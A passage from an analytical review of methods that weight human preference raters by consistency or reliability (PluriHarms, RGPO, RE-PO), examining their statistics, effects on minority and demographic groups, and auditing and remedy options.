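One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0, and another gave the two app requests 93 and 12. For the app requests, ordinary variation in a rater's scores could explain such gaps as well as the wording could. The average scores for the two app requests are almost equal, so the rewording raised scores about as much as it lowered them. If a rater's score for an unchanged request varied with a standard deviation of about 17 points, 22% of paired scores would differ by more than 30 points even if the wording had no effect. A standard deviation of 17 is large but not absurd for a request in the middle of a 100-point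 scale. The Goldman Sachs pair had a lower rate of such gaps partly because nearly everyone scored both questions close to zero, which leaves little room for variation.

The average did shift for the reactor pair, though the two requests arguably differ in more than wording, as discussed earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people scored two reworded pairs. The averages moved by 17.7 points per pair, but only one shift was statistically significant. They also report that only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a score by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, because at least one pair's average must have moved by 17.7 points or more, and two people out of 15 could hardly have caused that alone.

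### The 13-point gap in harm scores

The paper's most consequential claim is that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, so treating all raters equally makes the data too lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median of their inconsistency ratio. The more consistent half, who would be left after filtering, gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. Across all raters, the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm score.

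The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, though the paper's abstract describes them as the shift that filtering causes. The average of all raters lies midway between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

A bigger problem is that the ratio counts all variation within a harm theme as inconsistency, even when it comes from a rater separating mild requests from severe ones.

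This alone can make lenient raters look inconsistent. Suppose two raters score five requests about everyday matters and five about weapons, which range from mild to explicit. The strict rater objects to all five weapons requests, and the lenient rater objects only to the two most explicit.

| Rater | Weapons requests | Everyday requests | Average score | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
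| Strict | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10 each | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 | 10 each | 26 | 1.7 |

Each rater could repeat their own scores exactly a month later. The lenient rater objects to only some content on the theme, while the strict rater objects to all of it.

PluriHarms is especially prone to this because Li and colleagues deliberately varied severity. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 of these versions, with at most two from the same original request and most from the middle of the range. Raters' scores rose with the intended severity (correlation 0.59). Anyone who responded to severity as the designers hoped would have spread their scores out within a theme, which worsens their ratio.

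Unreliability may still explain part of the gap. If a request deserves a 95, a careless error can lower the score a lot but barely raise it, so careless raters will look lenient on very harmful requests. Having raters score a few dozen requests twice would show how much of the gap comes from carelessness. If lenient raters reproduced their scores as closely as strict ones, the 13-point gap would be a difference of opinion, and filtering by the ratio would remove permissive views from the data without making it more reliable.

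The researchers' own statistical model suggests that the ratio depends more on the theme than on the rater:

| Source of variation in the ratio | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Harm theme | 0.036 | 51% |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.026 | 37% |
| Rater | 0.008 | 11% |

One would expect this if some themes vary more in severity than others, since everybody's scores would spread out more in those themes. A rater's ratio on a single theme is therefore a poor guide to the rater.

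A rater's average over many themes is a better guide. The model has 2,216 observations from 97 raters, or about 23 themes each, and averaging over 23 themes would shrink the unexplained variance from 0.026 to about 0.001. The variance attributed to the rater, 0.008, would then be much larger than the unexplained variance, though the gap would be smaller in practice because many requests belong to several themes. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable trait that developers could predict in advance. In their model, age, education, politics and personality predict very little of it, but a trait can be stable even if none of those predict it. The averaged ratio probably captures something lasting about a rater, but the study doesn't settle whether that is unreliability or leniency.

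Another result from PluriHarms is evidence against treating much of its raters' disagreement as noise. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict the same rater's scores for the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's average scores for the 100 requests instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a rater scores everything high or low, but raters who answered at random would not have become more predictable this way.

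### How many majority labels changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts". This figure comes from a simulation in which they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50. They ran it with all the raters, then with only the more consistent half, then with only the less consistent half.

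Keeping only the consistent half of the raters changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms (11.3%), compared with the full group. Keeping only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The published figure of 18.6% appears to combine both sets of changes, since they add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, and no other combination of the reported numbers comes close. It would then include the effect of keeping the inconsistent raters, which nobody would want to do in practice.

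The flips in the two halves add up to 28, which is the number of requests on which the halves disagree. No request can flip in both halves, because when a group splits into equal halves, the majority of the whole group has to match the majority of at least one half.

Any split of the raters would produce some disagreement. If the share of raters who score a request above 50 were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the requests, and 100 raters were split at random into two halves, the halves would disagree on about 12 of the 150 requests. The true number is probably higher, because Li and colleagues favoured borderline requests. The study has no such random comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 17 flips come from selecting consistent raters and how many from having half as many raters. The filter also removed half of the raters, far more than the paper's discussion suggests when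 it refers to the "most inconsistent annotators".

None of this shows whether the 17 new labels are better than the old ones. That depends on whether the stricter half is right about them, which the study can't check because it has no outside standard for harm.

### How RGPO infers the true preference

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. This is hard to test directly with existing data, because in most widely used preference datasets no rater sees the same item twice. Disagreement between raters is much easier to find, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, which introduces RGPO, uses it to train models.

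RGPO begins with a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each pair of answers has one true label: A is better, B is better, or they are tied. It also gives each rater a table of habits, known as a confusion matrix, which records how often the rater gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie. Nobody knows the true labels or the habits at the start, so the computer works out both together:

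1. It makes a first guess at the true labels, for instance from a simple vote.
2. It fills in each rater's table by comparing the rater's labels with the guesses.
3. It recalculates the probability of each true label, giving more influence to raters whose tables show that their labels are informative.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true label is t is proportional to

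(overall share of pairs with true label t) × the product over raters of (rater's chance of giving their label when t is true)

To see how this differs from a vote, suppose all raters have the habits in this table and the three true labels are equally common.

| True label | Rater chooses A | Rater chooses a tie | Rater chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Tie | 30% | 40% | 30% |
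| B is better | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Two raters choose A, one chooses a tie and one chooses B. A would win a simple vote. The method multiplies 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0098 for A, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0108 for a tie, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.0014 for B. Dividing each product by their sum gives probabilities of 45%, 49% and 6%, so the inferred label is a tie. Training needs a winner and a loser, so RGPO discards the pair.

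Each rater's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their table, here (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.6. A rater who never declares a tie can't score above 0.67, however good their other judgments are. The score measures agreement with labels inferred from everybody's votes, so a rater who consistently disagrees with the others scores low, as with the jointly fitted sensitivities described earlier.

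The second part of RGPO weights the surviving pairs. It ignores ties and adds up the reliability scores on each side. The more evenly they split, the lower the pair's weight:

s = 1 − entropy of the split

weight = (tanh(s / λ) + 1) / 2

Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote, tanh levels off at 1 for large values, and λ controls how steeply the weights fall. The researchers mostly set λ to 1. If the raters are equally reliable, the weights are as follows.

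| Votes | s | Weight with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

These weights are mild, since an evenly split pair that is kept after the first step still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

### Gains on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

The researchers tested RGPO on two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 identified raters, some of them experts in the subject. From HelpSteer2, they used 11,824 pairs. They trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference labels without a separate reward model. They also tried two DPO variants, SimPO and IPO.

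An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 everyday requests, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult ones. The table shows the percentage of wins before and after adding RGPO, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Dataset and method | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard |
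|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
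| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised the win rate in 22 of the 24 comparisons, typically by about two points. The largest gains came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had lowered Llama-3's Arena-Hard score to 6.1%, from 36.9% with no preference training. RGPO recovered only part of that loss, so the model still scored lower on Arena-Hard than it had before preference training.

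The scores also come from an AI judge. They show that the models' answers improved by that judge's standards, but they don't measure whether the people who gave the labels, or any particular group of them, would like the answers better.

### Where the gains came from

The researchers ran Llama-3 with DPO on MultiPref again with one part of RGPO missing at a time.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
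|---|---|---|
| DPO with ordinary voting | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Inferred labels only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels. Weighting alone produced no gain, and combining it with the inferred labels added about one point. With 500 requests, a win rate near 45% has a standard error of about two points. Comparing models on the same requests is somewhat more precise, but a one-point difference is still very weak evidence that weighting helps.

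When the researchers used s itself as the weight, so that evenly split pairs had zero weight, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 35.5, the same as for ordinary DPO and two points below the version with no weights. Steep weights therefore seem to have cancelled the benefit of the inferred labels. The researchers attribute the drop to these weights being smaller, which they think weakened training overall.

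The RGPO experiments also covered six values of λ. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 36.1 to 39.1, a spread of three points, which is larger than RGPO's whole gain of 2.75. The highest score came with λ at 3, where the weights are nearly equal, ranging only from 0.50 to 0.66. On Arena-Hard, λ at 1 was best. These erratic differences give little reason to think that weighting pairs by agreement did much good.

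The inferred labels changed some winners and produced more ties, which were discarded. Ties rose from 12.3% to 29.0% of pairs in MultiPref and from 11.7% to 31.9% in HelpSteer2. This left RGPO with 19% fewer training pairs than ordinary voting in MultiPref and 23% fewer in HelpSteer2. The researchers also present shorter training times as a benefit of cleaner data, but the smaller number of pairs fully explains the 19% drop in DPO training time for Llama-3 on MultiPref.

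RGPO may work mainly by removing close calls, which Lin and colleagues found helpful without using any information about raters. A fair comparison would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the smallest margins in a simple vote. The RGPO researchers instead compared it with a version that removed every label whose rater had marked it "not-confident" or "random-guess". That version scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.2 on Arena-Hard, below RGPO on both. But the filter removed only 4% of the labels, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a fifth of the pairs are removed.

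The HelpSteer2 results add to the suspicion, because the published data doesn't identify the raters. The researchers instead treated all the first labels in the records as one rater's work, all the second labels as another's, and so on up to six. They acknowledge that this doesn't recover the real people, but point out that the six positions differ in their average scores and margins, and that the estimated reliabilities run from 0.48 to 0.70. RGPO still raised 11 of the 12 win rates by more than a tenth of a point. If the method helps this much without rater identities, its success is weak evidence that finding reliable people matters. Most of the gain could come from accounting for disagreement about the pair.

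Reliability scores can mislead even when the raters' identities are known. A few MultiPref raters had reliabilities below 0.4, which the researchers found was mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. The lay summary on the conference page for *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes the aim as focusing on examples "where people show strong agreement". RGPO does this, but it is different from finding raters who agree with themselves.

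### RE-PO and disagreement with the model

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, go a step further from internal consistency. They estimate the chance that each label is correct by combining the rater's reliability with the opinion of the language model in training. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability p, and the rater's reliability is η, the chance that the label is correct is

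w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The label counts with weight w, and the opposite label counts with weight 1 − w. A rater's new reliability is the average w of their labels. Suppose η is 0.9. If the model gives both answers equal probability (p = 0.5), w is 0.9. If it gives the rater's choice a probability of only 0.05, w drops to 0.32, and training pushes the model more towards the answer the rater rejected. A rater who keeps disagreeing with the model therefore loses influence, even if their own judgments are consistent.

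RE-PO improved the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all eight main comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The data didn't identify raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one rater. With a single reliability estimate, the method couldn't weight one person above another, so the gains must have come from discounting individual labels that were implausible under the model.

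A separate experiment on MultiPref used a reliability for each of its 227 raters. Compared with ordinary DPO, the win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3 and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. These are solid gains, but the experiment had no version that treated all the raters as one, so it is impossible to tell how much the individual reliabilities contributed.

The results are also sensitive to the settings. The 7-point gain came from Mistral-7B with DPO, which rose from 28.5% to 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting at 0.99 or 0.75 gave about 31%, and changing how quickly the reliabilities adjust gave 30% to 33%. Every setting beat ordinary DPO, but the 7-point gain is for the setting that scored best on the same benchmark.

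Cao and colleagues tested the reliability estimates by adding artificial errors to copies of a dataset, using labels from GPT-4o as the truth. The estimates followed the true error rates closely, so the method can evidently detect someone whose labels are partly random. But the test did not include anyone who sincerely prefers what the model has learned to reject, and such a person would produce many of the same low values of w.

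## Checking whose views lose weight

Consistency weighting can reduce people's influence in two ways. A social group, such as older raters or people working in a second language, may score lower on average and so count for less. An opinion may also lose influence while every group keeps its share, if the people who hold it judge less consistently than others in their group. Comparing demographic groups would miss the second kind of loss. PluriHarms may be an example, since demographic traits hardly predicted raters' inconsistency, yet filtering would have made the labels stricter.

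A group can also lose influence without any change in the labels. If older raters have lower consistency scores but the same mix of opinions as everyone else, giving them less weight leaves the results about the same. They could still reasonably object to having less say.

### A minority that wavers more

Suppose 20 of 100 raters hold a minority view and everyone gives the same number of labels. The minority's repeat-agreement is 0.65 and everyone else's is 0.80. The table shows how much of the total weight the minority keeps if the developers know these rates exactly.

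| Weight | Minority rater | Other rater | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 20.0% |
| Repeat-agreement (a) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 16.9% |
| √(2a − 1) | 0.55 | 0.77 | 15.0% |
| Log-odds of p | 1.23 | 2.06 | 13.0% |
| 2a − 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 11.1% |
| Cut-off at 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

With proportional weights, the minority has 20 × 0.65 = 13 of the 77 units of weight, or about 17%. In practice, the cut-off doesn't exclude the minority completely because the scores are noisy. With 20 repeats per rater, about a quarter of the minority would pass by chance and a fifth of the others would fail, so the minority would keep about 7% of the weight.

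These losses matter most when the other raters are divided. If all 20 minority raters choose answer B, B wins under equal weighting when more than 37.5% of the others also choose it. That threshold rises to 42.5% with log-odds weights and 50% with an exact cut-off.

Close splits are common in some kinds of data. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 40 people judged the safety of each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. A 22–18 split reverses if the larger side's average weight is more than 18% below the smaller side's, so even small differences in weight could change many of these labels.

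### Why a steady dissenter should be safe

The main argument that consistency weighting protects minorities is a comparison with consensus weighting. Dutta and colleagues imagine raters from two countries at war who are asked which side is winning. If most of the raters come from country A, a filter that removes outliers will remove the raters from country B. Weighting by repeat-agreement would not reduce either group's weight as long as its members give the same answers when asked again.

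Consensus filters can affect groups unevenly in real data too. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) describes using CrowdTruth to remove the lowest-scoring raters from a dataset of toxic comments. The filter removed 12 Republican-leaning raters, three Democrat-leaning ones and two independents. These numbers are small, and how uneven the effect was depends on how many raters of each leaning the dataset started with.

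*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because the researchers had lists of known spammers, people whose work had failed quality checks. In one dataset, 123 people, including 19 known spammers, judged the same 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowd workers, including 40 known spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of the job. The researchers scored everyone using CrowdTruth, average agreement between pairs of raters, and MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each rater is guessing. They then removed more and more of the lowest scorers.

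On the harm labels, MACE and pairwise agreement classified raters more accurately than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of raters. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters, because the filters were removing people who disagreed. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5%. That limit protects dissenters, but it allows the removal of at most six of the 123 raters, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would remain.

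Those filters all depend on agreement with other people, so their failure is a reason to measure self-consistency instead. But in the same study, most spammers' answers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give almost the same answer to every question. Under consistency weighting, someone who marks every conversation "safe" will receive the highest weight because they repeat every label perfectly.

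This finding is partly circular. The harm labels come from *DICES Dataset* (2023), which removed people for working suspiciously fast and for giving every conversation the same label. Some of the known spammers were therefore identified because their answers never varied. The warning still holds, because repeated questions can't expose people who always give the same answer.

Self-consistency filters have not proved politically neutral either, since ARTICLE removed a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ARTICLE has no robust way to tell justified disagreement from real inconsistency. A consistency score protects dissenters only if they judge as consistently as other raters, and they might not for several reasons.

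### Second languages and unfamiliar subjects

A rater working in a second language may miss a sarcastic remark on one reading and notice it on the next. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) looked for such an effect in hate speech labelling. They expected labels to be less stable when the language changed between English and German, but did not find this. Average repeat-agreement was 74.5%, almost the same as in the later two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues.

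This is mildly reassuring, but whether a text is hate speech often depends on a few words, whereas comparing two long chatbot answers takes much more reading. The later experiment provides no evidence on this because the researchers admitted only people in the United States whose first language was English. They chose the United States partly because some of the texts concerned American news, such as the controversy over the killing of George Floyd.

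Unfamiliar subjects could lower a rater's score even if they read English perfectly. Suppose a careful rater in India makes their usual choice 90% of the time on familiar subjects but guesses when two answers differ on a detail of American health insurance. If 30% of the repeated pairs involve such details, the rater's repeat-agreement is 0.72 (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.50), while an equally careful American who knows the subject scores 0.82. A single weight would then reduce the Indian rater's influence on every subject, including those they know well. The American would have the lower score if the material came from India.

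In a study by Aroyo and colleagues, pairs of raters in India averaged 0.064 on a measure of how far their answers differed, while pairs in the United States averaged 0.030. Unfamiliar material could explain the difference, but so could a wider range of opinion in India. The measure compares different people, so it can't show whether individual raters in either group were less consistent in their own judgments.

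Nineteen people took part again after four months, which allowed a direct check of their consistency over time. Eight of them contradicted themselves fewer than ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. These figures are hard to compare because Aroyo and colleagues report counts rather than shares of the judgments each person repeated. Only six of the 19 were in India, too few to compare the two countries.

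### Education, wealth, age and sex

The largest body of evidence on who is consistent comes from economics. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, working paper 2013, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) tested 1,182 adults from a Dutch panel designed to be representative. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that changed from one choice to the next. The computer would pay out only one of the accounts, chosen at random.

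Someone contradicts themselves in this task if one choice shows that they prefer division X to division Y and another shows the opposite. The researchers calculated how much they would have to shrink each person's budgets to remove all such contradictions. A score of 1 means that no shrinking was necessary. The average score was 0.881, which corresponds to shrinking the budgets by about 12%.

| Group with the lower average | Compared with | Gap in points (hundredths) |
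|---|---|---|
| Older people | Younger people | 5.1 |
| People on low incomes | People on high incomes | 3.3 |
| Less educated people | More educated people | 2.6 |
| Women | Men | 2.4 |

Choi and colleagues also found that, among 517 households, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, after accounting for income, education and other traits. They interpret consistency as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions.

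These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. The wealth estimates imply a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the groups differ by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Weighting raters in proportion to their scores would therefore shift little weight between groups. If half of the raters scored 0.85 and the other half 0.90, the lower-scoring half would still have 48.6% of the weight. A cut-off has a larger effect. If two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores 0.4 standard deviations apart, removing the lowest quarter of all raters removes 31% of the lower-scoring group and 19% of the other.

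Results from other samples are more mixed. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) uses a stricter test, which measures how closely people's choices fit expected utility theory, a standard theory of decisions under risk. More educated people fit the theory more closely in the Dutch sample, but the difference was not significant in either of two other samples. Income made no significant difference in the Dutch sample. In one of the other samples, wealthy households fit the theory more closely than poor ones.

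A person's consistency in one setting is also probably a poor guide to their consistency in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China a task similar to the Dutch one. They found no correlation between the customers' consistency on the task and in two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. Another 302 customers made choices about risk, food and sharing money, and their consistency was moderately correlated across the three tasks. Purchases also depend on seasons, discounts and chance, which may hide a weak relationship. Still, these results make it risky to assume that the Dutch gaps would be the same size among people comparing chatbot answers, though the gaps are a good reason to check for differences by age, income, education and sex.

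### Mixed feelings and extreme opinions

Some raters waver because they care about two things that conflict. For example, one answer to a question about a religious custom may be franker and the other more respectful. A rater who values both may choose differently on different days, while one who cares only about frankness will always make the same choice. Switching between criteria can also produce reasonable preference cycles.

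This case fits the political scientist John Zaller's account of survey answers, which Ghafouri and colleagues summarise. Zaller argues that people usually hold a mixture of considerations on a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), he and Stanley Feldman found that people who mentioned conflicting considerations gave less stable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such variation can be informative. They write that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which developers can measure and may reasonably train on.

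Suppose 70 of 100 raters each choose A 75% of the time, and the other 30 always choose B. Each of the 70 has a repeat-agreement of only 0.625, while each of the 30 has a repeat-agreement of 1. With equal weights, A receives 52.5% of the labels. With weights proportional to repeat-agreement, A receives 44.5%, so the minority's preference wins. People with mixed feelings have lost influence, even if no demographic group has.

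Extreme opinions have a similar advantage. Extremity is one of the features psychologists associate with strong attitudes, which Krosnick and Petty, in *Attitude Strength* (1995), describe as those that last, resist change and affect what people think and do. The Bradley-Terry model also leads us to expect this advantage. The table shows three raters who all prefer A but see different gaps between the answers.

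| Gap in the rater's own scores | Chance of choosing A | Repeat-agreement | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 3 |

The last column equals the first because the log-odds of a choice in this model are the gap between the scores. If developers measure consistency on contested pairs, log-odds weights therefore give more weight to people who feel more strongly. Some people would welcome that, since an unweighted vote counts mild and passionate preferences equally. But developers who want this effect should say so and ask raters directly how strongly they feel, because a consistency score also depends on how careful and attentive raters are.

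The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues supports the mechanism, since people changed their answers more often when their own values gave two patients similar scores. It doesn't show that people with extreme politics or unusual values are steadier in general. No study of preference labels appears to have tested that.

### How to audit the weights

An audit needs the original labels, including those from raters the developers removed, but these records are often lost. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that still had both several people's answers to each question and the answers of known spammers.

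Developers can start by comparing groups' average consistency on the same repeated pairs. Averaging makes this much easier than ranking individuals. With 20 raters in one group, 80 in the other and 20 repeated pairs per rater, the difference between the averages has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to detect the 15-point gap in the worked example, but not gaps as small as most of those in the Dutch study. Developers should also add up each group's weights, because the same gap in scores can remove a little of a group's influence or nearly all of it, depending on the weighting formula.

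Comparing raters by opinion takes more care. Developers could sort raters by their choices on one set of pairs, for instance into those who usually prefer blunt answers and those who usually prefer gentle ones. They should then measure consistency on a different set. If they used the same pairs for both, a rater who chose the wrong answer by mistake would look both more moderate and less consistent.

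Raters who guess will look moderate on any set of pairs, so the repeated pairs should include some easy ones. Careless raters answer inconsistently on both easy and contested pairs. If moderates are less consistent than other raters only on the contested pairs, mixed feelings are a better explanation than carelessness.

Developers can next compute the labels with and without the weights and count the pairs whose winner changes. To interpret this count they need a baseline, which the PluriHarms study lacked. They can get one by shuffling the weights among the raters at random, recomputing the labels and counting the changes, perhaps a thousand times. If the real weights change 17 winners and shuffled weights usually change about 15, then which raters got which weights made little difference to the number of changes.

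The direction of the changes also matters. If 14 of the 17 changes made the labels stricter, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, assuming both directions were equally likely. But more of the close pairs may lie just on one side of the line, so the shuffled weights are again a fairer comparison. Developers should also check the spread of opinion on each pair, which can shrink without changing any winner. In the spam study, CrowdTruth sharply reduced the variety of answers.

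Someone then has to read the pairs whose winners changed, ideally without knowing which label came from the weighted data. The weights are working as intended if most of the changes correct plain errors, such as votes for an answer with a false statement. But if most of them replace gentle answers with blunt ones, the weights have given more influence to raters who prefer bluntness.

Raters with low scores deserve the same attention. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected judgments of AI-generated images, describes a sensible procedure. Software flagged raters for several kinds of suspicious behaviour, including high inconsistency. Rather than penalising these raters automatically, researchers read their raw answers and comments, checked how long they had spent on individual items, and considered whether the inconsistencies had a reasonable explanation.

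### Remedies and what they protect

One remedy is to score raters only against others in their own group. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) developed a statistical model that does this for consensus scores. In the model, each group has its own correct label for every item, and a rater either gives that label or answers from personal habit, regardless of the item. The model estimates the labels and each rater's reliability together.

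Researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, who labelled 500 items. Each item kept only five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard models got worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of rater reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Raising the rate of careless answers from zero to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels by about 4% on average.

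The simulation suited NUTMEG because everyone in a simulated group shared one opinion. Real groups include dissenters, whom NUTMEG would treat as unreliable, just as ordinary consensus weighting treats a minority. Also, with five labels per item and a minority that makes up 20% of raters, about a third of items have no label from the minority (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the model has to infer the minority's view from other items or leave it blank.

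The equivalent for self-consistency is to rescale the weights so that every group has the same average weight. This protects groups whose members score lower because of language or unfamiliar subjects. It also hides real differences in care, such as when one labelling company's staff have too little time to read the answers.

Developers can instead fix each group's share of the total weight by multiplying each rater's weight by the group's intended share divided by its current share. A group that should have 20% but has fallen to 13% gets a multiplier of 1.54. Developers have to choose the intended shares, and recruitment alone doesn't guarantee them. The DICES project aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, formed from three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories, and then removed 19 of its 123 raters. With about ten people in each group, removing three from one group would shrink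 it by almost a third. Fixing the shares afterwards restores the group's weight, but that weight then depends on fewer people.

A cap on the weights needs no information about groups. If no rater may count for more than R times as much as another, a view held by a share m of the raters keeps at least

m / (m + (1 − m) × R)

of the total weight. For a 20% minority, the guaranteed minimum is 16.7% if R is 1.25, 14.3% if R is 1.5 and 11.1% if R is 2.

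The remedies protect against different losses. The table uses the earlier example of 20 minority raters and log-odds weights. It covers two cases, one where the minority view belongs to a known social group and one where it is equally common in every group.

| Remedy | Share if the view belongs to one group | Share if every group includes the view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Scoring within groups | 20.0% | 13.0% |
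| Fixing group shares | 20.0% | 13.0% |
| Cap with R = 1.25 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Both group-based remedies work fully in the first case and do nothing in the second. The cap helps in both, but it also limits how far developers can reduce the weight of people who click at random. Developers can deal with those people separately by removing only raters who score close to chance. Suppose everyone in the example repeats 20 pairs, and the developers remove those who give the same answer both times on ten or fewer. They can expect to lose two or three of the 100 raters, which is within the 5% limit that Fleisig and colleagues recommend, and the minority keeps about 18% of the weight.

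### Should every rater have an equal vote?

Philosophers have long debated whether better judges should have more votes. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that educated people may share biases that outweigh the benefit of their knowledge. The same could be true of consistent raters. If the Dutch results carried over, consistency weights would favour people who are younger, richer, better educated and male, and would amplify any blind spots those people share.

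A further objection applies when raters stand in for the public. Elections don't test voters for consistency, and those who would choose differently next week still get a full vote. On this view, the hesitation of people who are torn is part of public opinion. Developers also choose the repeated questions, the formula and the cut-off, so they can affect the outcome without arguing for any particular result.

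The reply, based on Ghafouri and colleagues' argument, is that equal weighting isn't neutral either, because answers with no view behind them distort the result. Weighting every label equally also gives more influence to raters who label more.

The harm these answers do depends on how people without a view respond. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a view and prefer A by 40 to 20, while the other 40 have none. If the 40 guess, A's expected share falls from 67% to 60%. A still wins in the full group, but a random panel of five would choose A only 68% of the time, down from 79%. If the 40 instead pick the longer answer, and B is longer, B wins by 60 to 40 even though most people with a view prefer A.

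Consistency weighting reduces the influence of raters who guess, but their answers mostly cancel out in a large group anyway. It makes the other problem worse by giving more weight to raters who always pick the longer answer, since they are perfectly consistent. The reply is therefore right about the distortion, but it supports consistency weighting mainly where few people judge each pair and those without a view answer at random.

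Raters who have a view but often slip also lose influence before anyone applies a weight. If a rater makes their usual choice with probability p, their labels move the result towards that choice in proportion to 2p − 1, because the slips cancel some of their other labels. In the worked example, this is 0.55 for the minority and 0.77 for everyone else. The minority makes up 20% of the raters but therefore has only 15.0% of the total influence under equal weights. Log-odds weights reduce this share to 9.5% by counting the same slips a second time.

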